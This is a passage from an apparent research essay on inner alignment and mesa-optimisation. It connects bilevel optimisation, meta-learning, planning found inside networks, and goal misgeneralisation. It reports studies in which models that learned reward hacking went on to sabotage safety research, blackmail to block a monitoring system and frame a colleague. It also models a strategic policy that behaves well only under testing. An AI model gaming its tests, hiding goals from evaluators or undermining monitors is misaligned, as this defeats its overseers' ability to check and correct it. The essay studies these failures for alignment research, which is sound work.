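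One family of tasks was the bandit problem, a choice among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown chances of paying out. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a leading human-designed method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance, so the network could represent a better procedure than reinforcement learning had found.

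*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) trained a similar network on 20,000 two-armed bandits, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new ones. The network still improved as it played each bandit, and it beat two standard methods, though not the Gittins index. Without the reward input, performance fell to chance.

Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning routinely describe two loops. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the training of the weights the "outer loop" and the learning that then happens in the network's activity the "inner loop". *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) gives a formal version in which the outer loop produces parameters θ and the inner loop is a function f_θ that turns experience of a task into a policy.

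The loops need not be separate parts of the system. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the division is only theoretical in RL², where a single network represents the policy. According to *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021), such a network can also be described with one level, as learning to act optimally in one large, partly observed environment. The identity of the current task is then part of what the network must infer.

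People wrote the reward in these experiments, but not the procedure that turns past rewards into choices. The drop to chance shows that the procedure depends on the reward signal. A stricter test would swap the 0s and 1s in that signal after training. A network that follows the signal should then settle on the arm with the lowest actual reward rate.

### When the reward exists only in training

An RL² network receives rewards while it works, so it need not contain any description of what earns them. Jan Leike's definition of inner alignment in *What is inner alignment?* starts by removing this help:

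1. Each task provides observations but no rewards.
2. At the end of a task, the training code calculates the total reward and uses it to update the weights.
3. To do well on a new task, the network must therefore judge from observations alone which outcomes would earn reward.
4. It can do this only with some internal stand-in for the reward function, which may be difficult to find or inspect.
5. The network is inner misaligned if this stand-in doesn't match the desired reward function on the tasks it meets after training.

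Leike's example is a bandit in which each pull returns an observation o, which is a list of numbers, instead of a reward. The unseen reward is r = f(o), where f is a fixed function. The network has to approximate f, and the approximation may be poor when the observations change.

For instance, suppose each pull returns two numbers and the true reward is the first. In training the two numbers are always equal, so a stand-in that uses the second number works just as well. After training, arm A returns (1, 0) and arm B returns (0, 1). A network that uses the second number tries each arm once and pulls B from then on. In 100 pulls it gets a true reward of 1, while a network that uses the first number gets 99. Both networks explore efficiently and settle on the arm that scores best by their own stand-in.

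The same thing could happen without numbers. Leike imagines a language model that learns new board games from written rules. If players describe a game in an unfamiliar way, the model might misunderstand how to win and then plan well for the wrong result.

The word "stand-in" can suggest that the network contains a representation of an objective, which the argument doesn't establish. In the bandit, the network needs only to rank the arms, and in a very small problem a stored table of responses could produce the same choices. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach in which a researcher may treat such a system as pursuing an objective if that predicts its behaviour well, even if the objective has no obvious physical counterpart inside the system. This is useful for prediction, but it leaves open whether the system contains an objective that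 could be read or edited.

Leike also compares the stand-in with the desired reward, whereas Hubinger and colleagues compare the mesa-objective with the base objective. If f were wrong and the network copied it perfectly, this would be an inner failure under Leike's wording and an outer failure under the 2019 definition.

Leike argues that developers can reduce inner alignment to problems they must solve for outer alignment anyway. If they have a reward function they trust on the new tasks, they can retrain the network on them. They would need reliable ways to evaluate behaviour and to detect that the tasks have changed. Where mistakes could be serious, they would also need the network to explore safely until the update is complete. Retraining works in the bandit because, once training includes arms whose two numbers differ, relying on the second number earns less reward, and training can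 correct this.

This is a good argument about how to repair a mismatch, but it doesn't show that solving outer alignment would prevent one. The reward function in the bandit was correct throughout, and the network still earned 1 instead of 99. Retraining comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic, and a deceptively aligned network may not fail while developers are evaluating it.

The network may also cause its tasks to change. Leike describes a board-game system whose toxic language changes who uses it, and the new users prefer different games. Developers would then have to update the reward and retrain before the system's behaviour shifted the tasks further. Leike acknowledges that this requires care, particularly when the reward comes from a model of human feedback that must also keep up with the change.

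### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, provided early evidence of an optimisation process that nobody had programmed. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained them to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Many of the sequences each followed a different linear rule, so the network had to infer the rule from the earlier items.

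Take the sequence 1, 2, 4 and a model that predicts each number as Φ times the one before. The two known steps give the loss

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)²

Gradient descent from Φ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 gives Φ = 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The prediction for the number after 4 is therefore 4, then 6, then 7, approaching the correct answer of 8.

A simplified attention layer can take the first of these steps without explicitly computing a gradient. It multiplies the current number by each earlier number to measure their similarity, then uses the results to weight the numbers that came next:

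0.1 × (2 × 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 4

This matches the prediction made after one step of gradient descent. Here Φ exists only in the network's temporary activations, and the trained weights don't change.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that one-layer networks of this kind learned the one-step algorithm almost exactly. They could see the algorithm in the trained weights, and moving gradually from those weights to hand-constructed ones caused almost no loss of performance. The evidence for standard transformers with several layers was less direct. Their early layers paired neighbouring items, as the theory requires, and their errors fell with sequence length much like those of a many-step version of the algorithm.

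A later paper, *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024), limits how far this finding extends. It proves that the trained transformer performs one step of gradient descent when the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not perform ordinary gradient descent on this loss.

Nobody wrote L into the network, though the training loss also measured errors in predicting the next item. A change of task showed the difference between L and the training loss. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks a series of inputs and answers (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). The useful pairs are x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, but the networks had learned to pair every item with the next, so they also predicted x₂ from y₁, although the two are unrelated. The n − 1 false pairs in a series of n examples made the networks less accurate, and at first errors rose as more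 examples arrived. A separate least-squares program that used the same pairs had a similar error curve.

The proposed objective predicted a specific failure outside the training tasks, which is better evidence for it than success on those tasks. But the objective is still about fitting a sequence, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the networks pursued any outcome beyond accurate prediction.

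### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Game-playing agents are a clearer case of planning actions. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network trained on this game without any built-in model of what its moves would do.

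The experimenters first trained linear probes, simple classifiers for recovering a given fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes could recover whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the experimenters made the agent wait for five moves, the routes became more accurate.

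To test whether the routes controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of the same size in random directions.

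| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans were therefore causes of the agent's moves, and not just by-products of choosing them.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's internal state is 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each covering the whole board. In some channels, high activity on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 of these path channels. Erasing their stored contents at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other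 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The weights that connect these channels extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Once they understood this, Taufeeque and colleagues increased the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. The network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level.

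They conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, one that plans actions. The evidence of planning is strong, because they could read the plans and change the agent's moves by editing them. They also found the main features of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

What the network optimises is harder to establish. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions earn more reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that activity in the path channels acts as a learned estimate of value, but this activity doesn't reflect a path's length. The network tends to take the shorter path because its planning process extends paths gradually and the shorter one usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

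Optimisation theory separates an objective from the method that solves it. In this network, the preference for short paths belongs to the method. A perfect planner given the same stored values would have no reason to prefer the shorter path. Anyone describing the network's objective therefore has to specify whether it includes such preferences. The 2019 definition requires an objective that is explicitly represented inside the system, which suggests leaving them out.

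The interventions also changed plans more directly than goals. Marking a square as part of a route specifies which way to go. Editing the goal could, for example, make the network treat an empty square as a target. If that edit worked, the agent should find new routes to the square from many starting points, avoid obstacles and leave the box there.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess network to longer move sequences and alternative moves. A representation of future moves is evidence that the network looks ahead, but it does not by itself show how the network ranks one line of play above another.

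### Planned words in language models

Language models write one word at a time, but sometimes they appear to prepare for a later word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" before the model began the second line, and altering that representation changed both the rhyming word and the words before it.

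Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this result to define planning. To count as planning, a model must contain a representation that causes it both to produce a particular word or idea later and to write text that leads up to it. Being able to predict the word from the model's activity isn't enough, because a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs but need not plan them.

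They tested the Qwen-3 family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to produce "an" before it reaches "accountant". The smallest models always produced "a", while the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing the internal features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had got it wrong, including in some of the medium-sized models.

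Longer plans were rare. Hanna and Ameisen edited the rhyme features at the end of a poem's first line, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they had chosen a rhyme in advance. But the words before the rhyme did little to prepare for it. The models were about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words they had originally written as after the words they wrote under the edit.

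In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break could recover information about the coming rhyme. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model the effect was close to zero, and the rhyme depended instead on the activity at the last word of the first line.

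The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%, but the contrast with the other models is still large. If Ma and Rui had used only probes, they would have found apparent plans at the line break in models that didn't use those plans.

*What's the plan?* (2026) also compares planning in several language models and describes mechanisms similar to those in Haiku. Such findings show that a model can select a later word in advance and sometimes write towards it. They don't show that it compares candidate lines by a general criterion, such as how well they rhyme and make sense, or that it pursues anything after the poem ends.

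A hidden goal would be harder to trace than a planned word because it may not show in any single output. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from broader actions, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and tracing their internal causes, which they note little research has done. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear whether apparent reasoning in larger AI agents involves optimising an internal goal.

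### Networks with a written loss inside

In some networks, the designers build an optimisation problem into a layer. Von Oswald and colleagues did this after finding gradient descent in ordinary transformers. Their "mesa-layer" finds the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σ ‖v − Φk‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

The sum runs over the sequence so far. For each item, the key vector k is an input, and the value vector v is the output Φ should give for that input. The last term discourages large entries in Φ, and λ controls how strongly. The layer then applies Φ to a third vector, the query, to produce its output. On the artificial sequences, a two-layer network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed a seven-layer transformer.

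This is a literal bilevel problem. Training chooses the network's weights to reduce the prediction loss, and the mesa-layer finds the best Φ for those weights. Despite the layer's name, its optimiser isn't a mesa-optimizer in the original sense, because the designers put it there. Hubinger and colleagues discuss how designers could build in the search procedure and leave the network to supply the objective.

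The mesa-layer's objective emerges partly through training. Designers write the loss formula, but training determines the keys and values that go into it, and these determine what task the layer performs. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, suppose each key is a number and its value is the number that follows. Without the penalty, the solution is Φ = 2, and the layer predicts the next number. If each value is instead the number that came before, the same formula gives Φ = ½, and the layer reconstructs the previous number.

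Test-time-training layers use a related design. They take a gradient step on an explicitly written loss as each part of the input arrives, so a small model inside the network keeps learning after the main training ends. MesaNet (2025) develops the mesa-layer for language modelling and uses an iterative solver to nearly minimise the loss at each position. *Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, describes whole networks as collections of nested learning problems and treats momentum as a level of its own.

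These designs make the lower-level loss easy to read, and a good solver can ensure that the network minimises it, but neither is enough to identify the objective of the whole network. For example, two maze agents might each have a mesa-layer that uses past moves to estimate how an action will change the agent's position. The two layers receive the same keys and values, minimise the same loss and reach the same solution. However, later parts of one agent use the estimates to reach doors, while later parts of the other use them to reach red objects. In mazes where every door is red and nothing else is, the two agents can behave identically, and the mesa-layer's loss can't be used to tell them apart.

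## When many solutions score equally well in training

The door-seeking and red-seeking policies solve the training problem equally well, because both earn the full reward when every training door is red. In bilevel theory, such a tie is a response set with several members, and the upper-level score depends on which member the lower level returns. This part of the theory comes closest to inner misalignment. It doesn't assume that the policies search, since two policies can tie whether they plan their routes or use stored responses.

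### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

A bilevel problem with ties is incomplete until someone states how to break them. Grazzi and colleagues set out two opposite rules. The optimistic rule assumes that the lower level returns whichever of its solutions is best for the upper level, and the pessimistic rule assumes that it returns the worst. If a higher F is better, the two problems are:

optimistic: choose u to maximise the highest F(u, w) among all w in S(u)

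pessimistic: choose u to maximise the lowest F(u, w) among all w in S(u)

In the maze case, let u be the set of training mazes and w the trained policy. Let F be the policy's average reward in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. Suppose training on red doors can produce only the door-seeking and red-seeking policies, so the response set contains those two. The door-seeking policy scores 1 on F and the red-seeking policy scores 0, so the optimistic value of training on red doors is 1 and the pessimistic value is 0.

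The rule can also change what the designer should do. Suppose the designer could make half the training mazes like the blue-door ones, at a penalty of 0.1. The red-seeking policy would then average 0.5 in training and would no longer be in the response set.

| Training mazes | Policies in the response set | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red doors only | Door-seeking and red-seeking | 1 | 0 |
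| Half with blue doors, at a cost of 0.1 | Door-seeking | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A pessimistic designer would buy the extra mazes, but an optimistic one would not. Grazzi and colleagues also describe a compromise that weights the optimistic value by λ and the pessimistic value by 1 − λ. Training on red doors only is then worth λ, so the extra mazes are worth buying if λ is below 0.9.

Most research concerns the optimistic problem, partly because the pessimistic one is harder to solve. Grazzi and colleagues classify tuning training settings as optimistic and adversarial learning as pessimistic. Vicol and colleagues doubt that either rule suits tuning. The optimistic rule assumes that training will return the network with the best validation score among those that fit the training data equally well, but ordinary training does not select for that network.

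### What training algorithms return

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways. Researchers call such a network overparameterised. Two parameters and one example are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model values an object by adding d if it is a door and r if it is red. Training on a red door with a target value of 1 gives the loss

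(d + r − 1)²

Every pair with d + r = 1 gets a perfect score in training. The pair (1, 0) assigns value only to doors, and (0, 1) only to redness. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both numbers equally and stops at (½, ½), while from (0, 1) it does not move. For quadratic losses like this one, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to where it started. The designer's preference between doors and red things has no effect on the result.

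The formula for the hypergradient also fails when there are ties, because it uses the inverse of the Hessian. Raising d and lowering r by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse.

Vicol and colleagues studied two ways of running a bilevel algorithm when the lower level has multiple equally good solutions. A cold-start algorithm resets the weights to the same starting point whenever the upper-level variable changes, then trains from there. A warm-start algorithm continues from the current weights, which takes much less computation and is more common in large applications. The two are equivalent if the lower level is strongly convex and training always runs to convergence, but otherwise they can return very different networks.

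The two-parameter model shows why. Suppose the upper level alternates between two training examples, a red door worth 1 and a red object worth 0 that is not a door. Cold-start training gives (½, ½) on the door and (0, 0) on the other object, however often they alternate. Warm-start training produces this sequence:

(0, 0) → (½, ½) → (½, 0) → (¾, ¼) → (¾, 0) → (⅞, ⅛) → …

The model approaches (1, 0), which is right for both examples, although it trains on only one at a time. Each step moves to the nearest solution for the current example and so keeps part of what the model learned from earlier ones. Someone who saved only the red-door example and retrained from scratch on it would get (½, ½) again.

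Vicol and colleagues found the same effect in dataset distillation, which replaces a large dataset with a few synthetic examples. These examples are the upper-level variables. The lower level trains a network on them, and the upper level scores that network on the original data.

In one experiment, the original data formed two concentric rings, one for each class, and the algorithm could use only one synthetic point per class. Under warm starts, the two points moved around the circular boundary during training, and the network learned from their whole path. Its loss on the original data was almost as low as if it had trained on those data directly. Training a new network on the final two points, or on any earlier pair, gave a poor boundary.

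The researchers then distilled 10,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) into one synthetic image with an adjustable label, which gave 794 upper-level variables. They also tried using ten synthetic images, and other datasets including small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage of the original images that the resulting classifier labelled correctly. Guessing would score about 10%.

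| Method | MNIST, 1 image | MNIST, 10 images | CIFAR-10, 1 image | CIFAR-10, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 | 89.1 | 17.6 | 46.9 |
| Warm start | 90.8 | 97.5 | 50.3 | 59.8 |
| Warm start, then retraining from scratch | 12.9 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 8.9 |

With one MNIST image, the cold-start label soon settled on a mixture of three digits. The warm-start label kept changing, so the classifier in effect learned all ten digits. Most of what the warm-start classifier learned was therefore stored in its weights, not in the synthetic image.

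A more practical test gave a similar result. Vicol and colleagues trained digit classifiers on only 50 images and used validation data to tune a second network that altered those images. Validation accuracy was 92.81% with warm starts and 84.86% with cold starts, but retraining with the final warm-start settings gave only 9.15%.

A cold-start algorithm returns the solution that gradient descent reaches from a fixed starting point, and a warm-start algorithm returns one that depends on every earlier upper-level choice. Neither classical rule describes how these algorithms arrive at a solution. In distillation, the optimistic rule would select, among the networks that fit the synthetic points, the one that does best on the original data, and the pessimistic rule would select the one that does worst.

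The upper-level problem can also have many equally good solutions, and the method used to approximate the hypergradient may then determine which one is found. Vicol and colleagues adjusted the heights of 13 synthetic points so that a curve fitted to them would pass through one original point. Many sets of heights achieve this. Cruder approximations led to solutions with larger heights because they mostly left out the directions in which the lower-level loss has the least curvature.

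In these experiments, warm starts let information about the validation data reach the weights through repeated changes to the training settings, even though the data never entered the lower-level loss. Vicol and colleagues warn that this can make performance look better than it is. A developer who keeps adjusting a model's training in response to the same safety test could have this problem too.

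### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In experiments on goal misgeneralisation, trained agents settled on one of several goals that earned the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. Its agents still acted competently in new levels but appeared to pursue a different reward.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The coin still had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than an agent unable to see it would have. Agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when it was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization*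 (2022) reports a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues used two visual cues instead of a location. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was correct, but the agent could have earned it by seeking either the colour or the shape. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

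*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference. Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. The two experiments used different objects and networks, so they don't support a general rule about which cue agents will favour.

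Brown and Young also trained some agents on one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. To explain this, they built a model in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features. Each stage of training moves the weights to the nearest point at which the new goal has the required value. Vicol and colleagues' warm-start algorithm similarly moves to the nearest solution of each new inner problem.

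In the two-parameter example, suppose the first stage teaches the model that a red object other than a door is worth 1. This gives (0, 1). A second stage of training on red doors changes nothing, because (0, 1) already gives them the correct value. The result is a red-seeking agent. Training on red doors alone would have given (½, ½).

Brown and Young's model also lets some features influence learning more than others. If being a door has twice the influence of being red, training from zero on red doors splits the value 0.8 to 0.2 instead of equally. Brown and Young fitted 57 such settings to 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. Each agent had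 only one training run, so the experiments don't show how much chance alone would change its preferences.

### An adversary that chooses the training levels

Adding varied levels can break a tie, but they may have too little effect if they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how common they must be to matter. It uses regret, the best possible return in a level minus a policy's return there. In a maze with a blue door, the red-seeking policy has a regret of 1 − 0 = 1 and the door-seeking policy has a regret of 0.

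Suppose 1% of training mazes have blue doors. The red-seeking policy averages 0.99, so it is no longer tied for best. But real training may only get close to the best policy. If it accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it may still return the red-seeking one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can return a policy that pursues the wrong goal when the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

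Minimax-regret training replaces the average with a worst case:

choose a policy to minimise its highest regret over all distributions of levels

An adversary is a program that searches for levels where the current policy has high regret. Against the red-seeking policy, it would select mazes with blue doors, where the regret is 1 no matter how rare such mazes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible, its return is also within 0.02 of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

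The adversary holds the policy fixed and finds the levels where it does worst, whereas the pessimistic bilevel problem holds the training set fixed and finds the worst policy that solves it. Training on the adversary's levels then makes the wrong goal score badly, so it no longer ties with the intended goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods in three simple maze games and compared them with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. One method stores high-regret levels and replays them, while the other also edits them to make similar levels.

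In one game, the agent had to reach cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese, unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, having it off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the adversarial methods learned the right goal when only 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner, and some did so with even fewer.

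The methods fell short of the theorem for two reasons. First, an adversary that replays levels cannot select one that has never appeared. When no training level distinguished the goals, the editing method still succeeded if its edits could create such a level. Second, calculating regret requires the best possible return, but the practical version used the highest return seen so far.

This estimate worked badly in the third game, where agents collect keys to open chests and earn reward only for the chests. Ordinary training levels had many chests and few keys, and the test levels had the reverse. Agents seldom achieved the best return in the test levels by chance, so the estimates of regret were too low, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the exact best return instead, the editing method worked in all three games, even with only one distinguishing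 level in 100,000.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in exactly these cases. If so, an adversary would train the agent to pursue the error.

### Similar behaviour, different generalisation in language models

Language models show the same dependence on earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a fictional task in which a model chooses a ship for a trading run. Its motive could be to follow a charter of rules or to maximise profit. They trained two copies of a model, each on documents that favoured a different motive. They then gave both copies 8,192 examples in which the two motives always led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

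The copy first trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy first trained on text about profit chose profit 92% of the time. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same examples, so the difference came from their starting weights.

When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples (164) with cases that favoured the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13% and 46%. In CoinRun, a similar share of unusual levels helped agents learn the intended goal. When solutions otherwise score equally well, a small number of examples can therefore lead training towards or away from the intended one.

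The learning method mattered too. In another model, after supervised training on examples that fitted both motives, the charter-trained copy was 34% more likely than a control to follow the charter. After reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%.

The starting point can also change how far bad behaviour spreads. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes taking versions of a model from several points in its original training and fine-tuning each on insecure code. The same fine-tuning left some versions more misaligned and others slightly safer.

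Reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task, provides another comparison. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained in coding environments with exploitable flaws also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. A training prompt that presented the hacks as acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced both effects in *Shallow Beliefs*.

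Researchers trained an open 70-billion-parameter model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A program could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Some training runs added a prompt that included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models learned to hack with or without that prompt.

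Jose and Stastny then tested the models on unrelated tasks. In one, a model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to hack without the reframed prompt were more misaligned than those that had not learned to hack. Models trained with the prompt scored about the same as those that had not learned to hack.

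The prompt changes the model's training input, so these models are not tied solutions to exactly the same problem. But they do show that similar hacks, rewarded in the same way, can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. It remains unclear how reliable the remedy is. Jose and Stastny note that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models it tested.

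They also tried changing the starting point instead of the prompt. Before the programming task, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, even when challenged. After it learned to hack, however, its overall misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. The new starting point changed which solution training found, but the change was toward greater misalignment, which the model's stated approval of hacking had not predicted.

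Other experiments suggest that reframed prompts may hide a trait more than remove it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in four settings that asking for bad behaviour during training reduced how much of it a model learned. The prompts that had produced the most bad behaviour before training worked best. But Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, could easily bring back broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code with such a prompt. Telling the models "You are evil" brought it back, and a prompt about writing secure code also had some effect.

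### Where the parallel stops

The optimistic and pessimistic rules both need an upper-level objective that can score every tied solution. In the maze calculation, F could rank the policies only because it included blue doors. If the designer had never thought of blue doors, the optimistic and pessimistic values would have been equal.

In alignment, the worry is about inputs like these, which nobody has scored. Baines and colleagues' models show how an evaluation can miss an important difference. The charter-trained copies with and without the 2% of conflicting examples endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. An upper level that scored only conversations would have rated them almost equally.

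Defining F as a policy's lowest score over every possible input would cover inputs nobody has thought of, but nobody could compute that score, and someone would still have to decide what counts as good behaviour on each input. Minimax-regret training makes the calculation manageable by searching a set of levels people have built, with a reward they trust.

A model may also match the training objective for strategic reasons, as in deceptive alignment. The table adds such a policy to the maze case, one that seeks doors when it detects training or testing and seeks red objects otherwise.

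| Policy | Red doors, training | Blue doors, training or testing | Blue doors, after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-seeking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red-seeking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If F is the score in tests with blue doors, the red-seeking policy is the worst case under the pessimistic rule, and the strategic policy scores as high as the door-seeking one. Adding blue doors to the training mazes removes the red-seeking policy from the response set. The pessimistic value then rises to 1, although the strategic policy is still in the set and would score 0 after deployment.

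Minimax regret has the same limit. Its guarantee covers every mix of levels available to the adversary, but it does not cover deployment if a policy can distinguish deployment from all of those levels. None of the maze experiments produced a strategic policy. Their agents pursued the wrong goal openly as soon as a level allowed it, so the adversary could find the levels that exposed them.

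## The evolution analogy and two meanings of "inner objective"

Writers on alignment often use human beings, whom Hanada calls a famous example, to illustrate the same worry as the agents that ran past the coin or preferred the yellow gem. Evolution "optimized" humans to leave more offspring, but people act on motives such as pleasure, love and curiosity. Those motives led to offspring in the environment where humans evolved. Now people use contraception, and their taste for sweet food, which once helped them find scarce nutrition, makes them overweight.

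Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an organism's genes passed on by the organism itself and by relatives it has helped. In the usual analogy, selection is the base optimizer and fitness is the base objective. A human is the mesa-optimizer, and whatever that human wants is the mesa-objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, uses the analogy to argue that training on an exact loss function need not produce a system that pursues that loss. He says this is what happened "in the only case we know about".

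Evolution also has a bilevel structure, because it shapes creatures that then learn during their lifetimes. "Inner objective" can therefore mean either the objective that drives this learning or the goals that the learning produces. Much of the dispute over the analogy comes from confusing these two meanings.

### Learning, reward and values

People have used "inner" for three different things in a human being:

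1. the brain's learning process, which changes its connections in response to experience
2. the reward signals that drive this learning, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste
3. the values a person ends up with.

Genes build the circuits that respond to sweetness. The learning process strengthens whatever led to the pleasant taste, so a child who often eats plum cake comes to want plum cake in particular. As an adult, the same person may also want to eat less of it, though no gene refers to plum cake or to dieting.

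The sequence resembles the chain from a designer's choice of reward to a trained model, with natural selection in the designer's place. It contains two mismatches. The first is between fitness and reward. Sweetness, for example, used to be a good guide to nourishment and no longer is. The second is between reward and values. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, illustrates it with a button that would maximally stimulate a person's reward circuitry but also kill a beloved relative. Most people wouldn't press it, so they are not maximising reward either.

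If we treat the brain's learning as the counterpart of AI training, the first mismatch is an outer alignment failure and the second is an inner one. In the usual analogy, the two together count as a single inner alignment failure.

Even the target of human learning is open to dispute. In the comments under Pope's post, Nora Belrose suggests that it is roughly the things that helped ancestral humans to reproduce, including sex, cooperation and fatty food. By that standard, people are fairly well aligned. Wei Dai replies that the lesson is then to lower one's aim until the target is easy enough. Dai adds that evolution had millions or billions of "training runs" to find such targets, with little risk of a global catastrophe if a run went wrong.

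### Pope's argument

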